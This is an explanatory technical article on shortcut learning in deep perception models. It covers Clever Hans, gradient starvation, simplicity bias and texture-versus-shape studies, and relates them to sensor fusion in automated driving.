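# Shortcut learning in deep perception models, and why end-to-end sensor fusion can inherit it

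## What a shortcut is, and how sensors are combined

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in their training data. Such a model scores well as long as the cue still accompanies the right answer, but fails when it no longer does. Researchers know the problem best from neural networks that classify images. It matters for automated driving because cars encounter roads, weather and traffic that were not in their training data. Many driving systems also combine several sensors in a single network, so a shortcut in one sensor's data may determine the whole network's output.

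A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training data, a set of examples with known answers. Developers score the finished model on held-out test data, which are examples not used in training. They usually split the examples at random, so both sets share the same regularities. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A core cue, such as the shape of a cow, is an input feature that still indicates the correct answer after a distribution shift. A spurious cue, such as the grass under the cow, goes with the correct answer in the training data but is not a reliable sign of it elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, so it works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change.

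A horse named Hans is a historical example of shortcut learning. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s, and Hans answered sums and questions about the calendar by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse depended on seeing a questioner who knew the answer. When Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, 98% of the answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% were right if nobody present knew it. In another test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number to the horse, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could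 not.

The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by deliberately prompting wrong answers. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. More of the usual exhibitions would not have exposed Hans's reliance on the cue, because in them the questioner knew the answer and stood in view.

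### Four kinds of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the same failure with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the arrangement changed, so it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules would have worked on pictures with the original arrangement: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing only on such pictures therefore cannot show which rule a network has learned.

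Their scheme sorts decision rules by how far they carry:

| Kind of rule | Example with stars and moons | Training data | Similar held-out data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting rule | Memorise the training pictures one by one | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by location | Works | Works | Fails |
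| Intended rule | Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

An ordinary held-out test therefore detects overfitting but not shortcuts. Papers in the field call test data similar to the training data "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) and shifted test data "o.o.d." (out of distribution).

The bottom row of the table is less objective than the others. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging, and for hard problems nobody can write it down, which is why people use machine learning. The choice of network also affects which rules can be learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location rule.

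The best-known example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A network trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts fails on cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to sort green landscapes from beige ones. Later accounts can leave out that this was hypothetical. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), for example, describes it as the behaviour of a trained classifier. Geirhos and colleagues cite the narrower, measured finding that networks misclassify cows in unexpected places such as a beach.

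Suppose a training set has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels. In 950 of the 1,000 images, the cow stands on grass or the camel on sand, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are switched. A rule that uses only the background, labeling grass as cow and sand as camel, gets 95% of the training images right and about 95% of held-out images from the same source. If only 5% of the test images had the usual pairing, the same rule would score 5%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

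A rule based on the animal's shape that misjudges one animal in twenty, whatever the background, scores 95% on all three sets. The training and held-out scores alone don't distinguish it from the background rule. Breaking down the held-out score by pairing would, because the background rule gets every familiar pairing right and every reversed one wrong. A large network could even keep the background rule and memorise the 50 exceptions, and so get a perfect training score without any usable knowledge of what a cow looks like.

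Arjovsky and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the practice of shuffling data before splitting it. The NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other. This discards the evidence about which cues hold from one writer to the next, which is needed to tell a core cue from a spurious one.

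### What makes a cue spurious

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) formally defines spurious correlations and shortcuts. A task maps a set of input features, F_input, to a set of target features, F_target. The input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended form a subset, F_relevant. A correlation between a target feature and an input feature outside F_relevant is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A dataset may therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores, and these are not shortcuts for that model.

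They distinguish two origins of shortcuts, using the example of a model that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between a watery background and the label exists in the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how the data was collected. More careful sampling would remove the signature's link to the label but not the background's.

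"Dataset bias" is the loosest of the related terms. Some papers use it for any spurious correlation. More strictly, it means a skew in how people collected or measured the data, which is one source of spurious correlations.

In causal inference, a "confounder" is a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlate. In the bird example, the animal's body and abilities influence where it lives and determine its label, so background and label correlate although neither causes the other. Machine-learning papers sometimes call the spurious cue itself a confounder, a usage that Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

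A cue can also be spurious with no confounder behind it. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case with three variables, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

A least-squares prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 for any σ². A prediction from both variables puts the weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. The weight on X₂ is about 0.91 when σ² = 10 and about 0.95 when σ² = 20. Minimising the training error favours X₂ because it is Y with a little noise added, which makes it the better predictor in this data. But its weight changes from one environment to another, and if something outside the system sets X₂ to a million, the prediction goes wildly wrong even though Y has not changed.

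Researchers do not agree on one test of spuriousness. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon, so their correlation is spurious but still useful for prediction. In the machine-learning literature they found four other standards: whether a cue is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether its use does harm. Steinmann and colleagues base their definition on relevance. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) emphasise generalisation, calling features spurious because their link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. An earlier version of the survey also called the spurious feature "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious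 cue can match the label perfectly in a given dataset. The objection seems right, since a perfect match would make the shortcut harder to notice. For driving, generalisation is the more practical standard, because an engineer can change the conditions and measure what happens.

### Sensors and driving systems

A driving model usually receives several kinds of input, which engineers call modalities. A camera records a dense grid of colours. It captures lane markings, the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights, but it does not measure distance directly, and darkness or glare degrades the image. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface about 30 metres away. This produces a cloud of 3D points that captures shape accurately but has no colour and gets sparser with distance. Fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. Radar works the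 same way with radio waves. Its image is coarse, but it works in the dark and in most weather, and the frequency shift of the echo shows how fast an object is approaching or receding.

Engineers combine these sensors because their strengths differ. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes camera-LiDAR fusion as combining visual features with geometry, and camera-radar fusion as combining appearance with velocity.

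Ego state is a different kind of input. It consists of the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and recent path, measured by wheel sensors, motion sensors and satellite positioning. It is a handful of numbers, compared with the millions of pixels in the camera images, and contains no information about other road users. It can still predict much of a recorded drive because a car's motion usually changes little from one second to the next.

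In a modular driving system, one module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, another predicts where the objects will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. Engineers can train and test each module against its own target. In an end-to-end system, they train all the parts together on the error of the final output, often the distance between the model's proposed path and the path a human driver took. An algorithm called backpropagation works back from the planned path to the sensor inputs, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error, and the training process then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Many designs are in between, with recognisable modules that are trained jointly.

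Any learned module in a modular design can acquire its own shortcuts, but a person can still check intermediate results such as the object list. An error computed only on the final path does not constrain which sensor the path depends on.

### Joint fusion and decision-level fusion

Fusion is the step at which a system combines its modalities. In joint fusion this happens inside one network whose branches train together, and the merge can come at different depths:

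- Early fusion stacks the raw data, or very simple features of it, before any further processing.
- Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own encoder, a sub-network that turns raw data into features, and merges the features partway through. Many driving models merge them on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the scene from above.
- Late fusion keeps the encoders apart until the end and feeds their final features into one shared output layer.

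In decision-level fusion, developers train a separate model for each modality and combine the outputs, for instance by averaging or majority vote. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion for vehicles, finds that feature-level fusion is the most widely used approach. HydraFusion, a system described in *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), switches between early, middle and late fusion depending on the driving scene.

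The case for joint fusion is that some information exists only in the combination of sensors. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uni-modal features, which a model can learn from one modality, from paired features, which it can learn only from two together. In the paper's formal model, a paired feature predicts the label through the product of two parts, one from each modality. On some classes of VGG-Sound, a collection of video clips with sound, the jointly trained network's accuracy was higher than the sum of the picture-only and sound-only models' accuracies. A driving counterpart might be a stationary radar echo straight ahead, which calls for braking if the camera shows a stopped lorry but not if it shows a bridge overhead. Averaging separate decisions from each sensor can lose this information.

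Writers use the term "late fusion" for two different things. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to a network that joins radar and camera features after separate encoders. *InterFuserDVS* (2026), also on driving, uses it to mean processing each modality independently and combining the high-level decisions. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) equates it with decision-level fusion of separately trained models. *UniCat* (2023), on recognising the same object across different cameras, uses the term for both joint and separate training. Two of its three "late-fusion" variants train on a shared error, and the third joins the features only after training.

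Written out, the two can look almost identical. Let f₁ and f₂ be the encoders for camera and LiDAR. A jointly trained late-fusion network with a linear output layer computes

W₁f₁(camera) + W₂f₂(LiDAR) + b

and trains every part on the error of that sum. Two separately trained models, once averaged, also yield a sum with one term for the camera and one for LiDAR. The difference lies in the training. In the joint network, the correction that reaches the camera encoder depends on how much of the answer the LiDAR branch already supplies. A camera model that trains alone has to reduce its error unaided.

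In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) compared late-fusion networks with groups of separately trained single-modality networks that used the same encoders. The groups were consistently more accurate when all training started from random weights. Du and colleagues likewise found that encoders from joint late-fusion training were worse than encoders trained alone. *G²D* (2025) credits late fusion with robustness when a modality is missing, but it uses the term for models that each train only on their own modality's data, so its claim does not conflict with these results.

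## Why training favours the easier cue

Training changes each weight according to how much the change would reduce the current error. The model therefore learns a cue early if the cue appears as large numbers in the input or if a simple rule is enough to use it. Once the model has removed most of the error using that cue, little error remains to make it learn others. This happens even in a model with only two weights.

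### Two cues in a linear model

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model receives a core cue of size 1 and a spurious cue of size 5, and in the training data both always have the sign of the label:

x₁ = y (core), x₂ = 5y (spurious)
output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared difference between label and output. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Each step changes a weight by the step size times the average of (label − output) × cue. The error, label − output, is the same for both weights, but the spurious cue is five times as large, so w₂ always moves five times as far as w₁. Training stops when w₁ + 5w₂ = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, including (1, 0), which ignores the spurious cue, but training from zero ends at w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26.

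The spurious cue therefore supplies 25/26 of the output. If it changes sign while the core cue stays the same, the output goes from 1 to 1/26 − 25/26, or about −0.92, which is wrong and almost as confident as before. The size of a cue counts twice because a larger cue gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger number.

Nothing in this training set could correct the model, since the two cues never disagree. Suppose instead that the spurious cue is right only 90% of the time. The average product of label and cue is then 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the spurious cue and 1 for the core cue. The first step moves w₂ four times as far as w₁, and the spurious cue's contribution to the output grows 20 times as fast. Full training on enough data would still end at (1, 0), because only the core cue is always right. With a step size of 0.01 and averages over unlimited data, the weights get there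 slowly:

| Step | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Output when the cues agree | Output when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.83 | −0.64 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.87 | −0.24 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

For the first 161 training steps, the model misclassifies every example where the spurious cue points to the wrong label. If training stops before then, the model still classifies 90% of the training data correctly.

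### Why a perfect core cue is not enough

Many explanations of shortcut learning assume that the core cue is noisy or hard to compute, so the model gains something by using the spurious one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where neither is true. The core cue predicts the label perfectly, and a linear boundary separates the classes. The spurious cue is either +B or −B, and its sign matches the label's with probability p. Models trained by gradient descent still relied on the spurious cue, for two reasons.

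One reason is the head start in the example above. The first step changes the spurious weight by an amount proportional to (2p − 1)B, which is 4 when p is 0.9 and B is 5. The later correction is much slower with logistic or cross-entropy loss, which classifiers usually train on, than with squared loss, because the gradients shrink as the predictions become more confident. With two cues of size 1, a spurious cue that is right 90% of the time, and exponential loss (a close relative of logistic loss), the spurious contribution levels off at about 1.1, while the core contribution grows roughly as ln(0.6t), where t is training time. The spurious contribution falls to a tenth of the core contribution when t is about 100,000, and to a twentieth when t is about 6 billion. With cues of equal size, the model soon classifies conflicting examples correctly, so the remaining reliance on the spurious cue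 does harm mainly when that cue is stronger in deployment than it was in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect in neural networks by changing only how often each pairing of cue and label appeared. They started with data in which the spurious cue agreed and disagreed with the label equally often, then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although this added no new images, networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the spurious cue, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

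The other reason is the size of the weights. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on these losses finds the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed safety margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that classifying more examples from the core cue alone takes larger weights. A model can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious cue for the majority and the core cue only for the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all examples. With B = 1, the spurious weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. It is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04 and falls to zero when r is 1.

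The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the paper observes that the weights grow but does not explain why. It concludes that classifiers fail under spurious correlations through several mechanisms, so one remedy may not address them all.

### Gradient starvation

The slow correction under cross-entropy loss is called "gradient starvation". Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features of different strength in *Gradient Starvation*.

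Cross-entropy loss multiplies each example's correction by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the margin m is how far the output already favours the correct class. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If an easy cue alone brings most examples to a margin of 5, the corrections that could strengthen any other cue are about 75 times weaker than at the start. In a fused network, one sensor can weaken the training signal for another in the same way.

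Formally, feature 1 starves feature 2 if the trained network's response to feature 2 falls as feature 1 gets stronger. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength in a two-class task. They treated the network as so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights.

Their experiments drop those assumptions. In one, a network with 500 hidden units separated two curved clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the experimenters moved the clouds just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

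A second experiment used coloured digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while a network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test data. Ease of learning explains only part of this gap. The experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, and colour was the better predictor in training as well as the easier one to learn.

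Changing the loss gives better evidence for starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, so that one cue could no longer drive the corrections to almost nothing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The penalised and ordinary networks both scored 9.4% on images that contained colour but no digit, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network had learned shape too. They tuned the penalty on the test conditions, which a developer could not normally do, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for practical gains.

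The same pattern appeared when a model classified photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. With ordinary training, the model correctly classified 94.6% of test images overall but only 40.4% of images of blond men. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%.

Gradient starvation can also help when the dominant cue holds in the test data, because leaving weaker cues unlearned protects the network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because it leaves the network no error from which to learn chess.

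### Simple and complex cues

In the linear example the easier cue was the larger one, but a cue can also be easier because a simpler rule extracts it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear cue needs one piece, while a "slab" cue needs several because the two classes alternate along it.

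Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and two cues that each predict the label perfectly. One cue is linear, and the other has three slabs, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. After training, the weights on the linear cue are large, while those on the slab cue have barely moved from their random starting values. This happens because the gradients from all examples push the linear cue's weights the same way, whereas the gradients from examples on opposite sides of the middle slab push the slab cue's weights in opposite directions and largely cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the outcome as steady growth for the simple feature and fluctuation for the complex one.

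Shah and colleagues then built images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photographs with random ones left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while randomly replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of the four networks reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

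In a further test, the simple cue could be right at most 95% of the time, while each of several seven-slab cues was right every time. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the experimenters scrambled the simple cue. With that cue removed, the same networks reached 100%. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates and other training settings without changing the result, although they note that this does not rule out settings that would. Averaging several networks did not lead to use of the complex cues either.

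These datasets are artificial, and their definition of simplicity is hard to apply to photographs, where nobody can count the pieces of a boundary for "cow". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) addressed the lack of a general definition of a feature, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Researchers also dispute how completely networks neglect complex cues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used spectral analysis to rank the features of networks trained on the digit-and-photograph task, kept the top ones, and found that the networks generally did respond to the photographs.

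In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network trained on inputs made of many values of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the core cue), so neither value is informative alone. The third value is a spurious cue that matches the label in most examples. They prove that the network's response to the spurious cue grows exponentially fast. Most examples then have a large margin, so learning slows and the core cue stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious cue is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the core rule if the spurious cue were absent.

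That theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the core rule too, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the spurious one. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer depend on the network having learned the core cue alongside the spurious one. There is therefore better evidence that networks learn the simpler cue first than that they never learn the complex one.

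### Predictivity and ease of extraction

To test how far ease can outweigh reliability, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call how reliable a cue is in the training data its "predictivity", and how easily a model can extract it from the input its "availability". (Other work uses "availability" for whether a fact can be read out of a trained model's internal representation.) They made a cue easier to extract by scaling it up, and harder by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

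The measure of bias is the model's reliance on the easier cue minus that of the statistically best classifier. The subtraction is needed because using an imperfect cue is often sensible when the core cue is imperfect too. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the easier one. With a large enough difference in scale between the cues, they favoured the easier one even when it was less reliable. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units.

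The pattern also held for a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, classifying simple images that contained a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle covered more pixels, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was the more reliable cue. Backgrounds usually fill more of an image than the object does, which offers one reason they so often become shortcuts.

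Hermann and colleagues also report that linear networks are unbiased. This is consistent with the two-cue example, despite appearing to contradict it, because they measure something different. Their experiments use imperfect cues, for which there is one best linear classifier, and rescaling a cue does not change that classifier's decisions. The example began with two perfect cues, so many solutions have zero error and the path of training determines which one is learned. Their theorem for linear networks concerns whether rescaling a cue changes the pattern of the predictions in a particular formula. It cannot, because only one pattern is available. For cues of size 1 and 5, that pattern is (x₁ + 5x₂)/26, which is the model learned in the example.

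For wide networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values and block negative ones, the theorem predicts greater sensitivity to the cue with the larger product of size and class separation. In the model, a cue that is right 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a separation of 1.04. The less reliable cue would have the greater influence once it is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its practical size. The main demonstration with an 85% cue used a scale ratio of 64.

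On photographs of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, ResNet-18's accuracy depended on the background more than the background's reliability as a cue justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. In real data, a cue's availability and reliability may be harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label.

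### A shortcut of one pixel

Size is not essential if a cue is consistent enough. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image. For each of the ten classes they chose a position and a colour that stood out from that class's original images, and used them throughout the class. Their purpose was to protect data from unauthorised training. They then tested the trained networks on unmodified images, where guessing gives 10%:

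| Network | Accuracy after normal training | Accuracy after one-pixel training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional) | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| CVT-7-4 (vision transformer) | 87.5% | 18.2% |

The objects in the altered images were still recognisable, as a ResNet-18 trained on clean images scored 99.5% on the altered training set. Yet even a network already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached the same poor solution after further training on the altered images.

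This is an extreme case, since the designers chose the pixel for its effect and it indicated the correct class in every training image. The cue was also easy to disrupt. Randomly blanking out patches of the training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.6% to 61.7%, and adding other random distortions raised it to 79.7%. With adversarial training, which adds small worst-case disturbances to the whole image, accuracy was 11.1%.

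A network's reliance on an easy cue seems to grow gradually as the cue appears in more images of a class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) placed a small patch on a varying share of the dog images in CIFAR-10. As the share increased, the network misclassified more ships that had the patch and more dogs that lacked it.

### Model size, data and pretraining

Larger networks can represent more complex rules, yet they can also rely less on core cues than smaller ones do. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* when they trained networks with a common remedy, which gives rare groups more weight in the loss. They measured worst-group error, the highest error among groups defined by both label and spurious attribute. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, the narrowest network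 had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower. On the bird photographs, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

Their explanation is that large models can memorise exceptions, and that training favours solutions which memorise fewer examples. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background rule leaves 50 exceptions. A small model cannot memorise them, and their extra weight gives it a high loss if it uses that rule. A large model can memorise them, so it keeps the background rule if a noisy shape rule would leave more exceptions, say 100.

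Larger models do not always do worse. Without the extra weighting, worst-group error was high at every size. When Sagawa and colleagues instead discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size, larger models did better, and worst-group error on the celebrity photographs fell to 15.1% with only 3.4% of the data. In the one-pixel experiments, size had no clear effect, and accuracy stayed between about 15% and 22% for networks from 0.37 million to 146 million weights. The shortcut held for every training image in those experiments, so there were no exceptions for a larger network to memorise.

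The amount of data matters separately from the size of the model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label caused by its errors

where N is the number of examples. If a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, and a core rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes none, the core rule becomes cheaper above 30,000 examples. More varied training conditions make the shortcut fail more often and so lower that threshold.

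Under the same theory, more data can eventually do harm. A complicated rule that recognises where each image came from, and adjusts its answer accordingly, may predict the training labels better than the core rule does. With enough examples, the better predictions outweigh the rule's extra description length, and the network favours a rule that can fail in a new place. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks switched cues in the predicted order. The theory explains why a threshold should exist, but it doesn't give the value for a driving dataset, because the description length of a rule for real traffic scenes is hard to calculate.

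Researchers also disagree about where the bias originates. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) traces it to architecture, especially the choice of activation function, and reports that its strength differs between architectures. It adds that gradient descent may reinforce the bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work in which networks with random, untrained weights already favour simple functions, which would make the bias a property of the design rather than of training. The two-cue example shows that gradient descent can produce a preference even in a linear model, where activation functions play no part. Both sources can therefore operate together, and changing the activation function alone would not remove every shortcut.

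Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, does not remove the preference either. Hermann and colleagues found the same sensitivity to backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs. Much larger models that process images and text have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, with about 7 and 11 billion weights, on images chosen for their misleading cues. As the share of such images increased, the models became more accurate on images with kinds of misleading cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but less accurate on ordinary images.

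In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a trade-off in regression between avoiding a spurious cue and keeping test error low on data like the training data. Some reliance on the cue can reduce that error, so a developer who selects models by their score on such data may select for the shortcut.

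## Visual shortcuts in image recognition and driving perception

In experiments with coloured digits or altered pixels, researchers plant the cue themselves, but in ordinary photographs nobody knows in advance which cues a network has learned. Ye and colleagues list backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical spurious features. To test whether a network relies on one of these, researchers change it in the image and measure how the network's answers change. Changing one property of a photograph usually changes others too, so several well-known findings have needed revision.

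### Texture and shape

A cat's outline and its fur both indicate "cat" in nearly every photograph. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. A style-transfer program repainted the shape of one object with the surface of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. People and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet then sorted the images into 16 categories. The scores count only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

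| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than a normally trained ResNet-50 under most kinds of image distortion, although not blurring. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one brought accuracy to 76.7%.

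Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches 9 pixels on a side and could not relate distant patches to each other. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on repainted versions.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the cue-conflict test. The "texture" often included colour and pieces of outline. It also covered both the object and the background, which made it the stronger signal. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

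Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much of the original accuracy remains. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. CLIP, in the last row, is a model trained to match images with their captions.

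| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Part shapes disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on the shapes of parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. Their results also have weaknesses. They acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares. They also selected most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them most confidently, and such pictures may contain more redundant cues than usual.

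A larger problem is that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two on a common scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features, and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

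1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

so a value of 0.3 means that the categories have lost 30% of their original separation. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping the image. This points back to texture.

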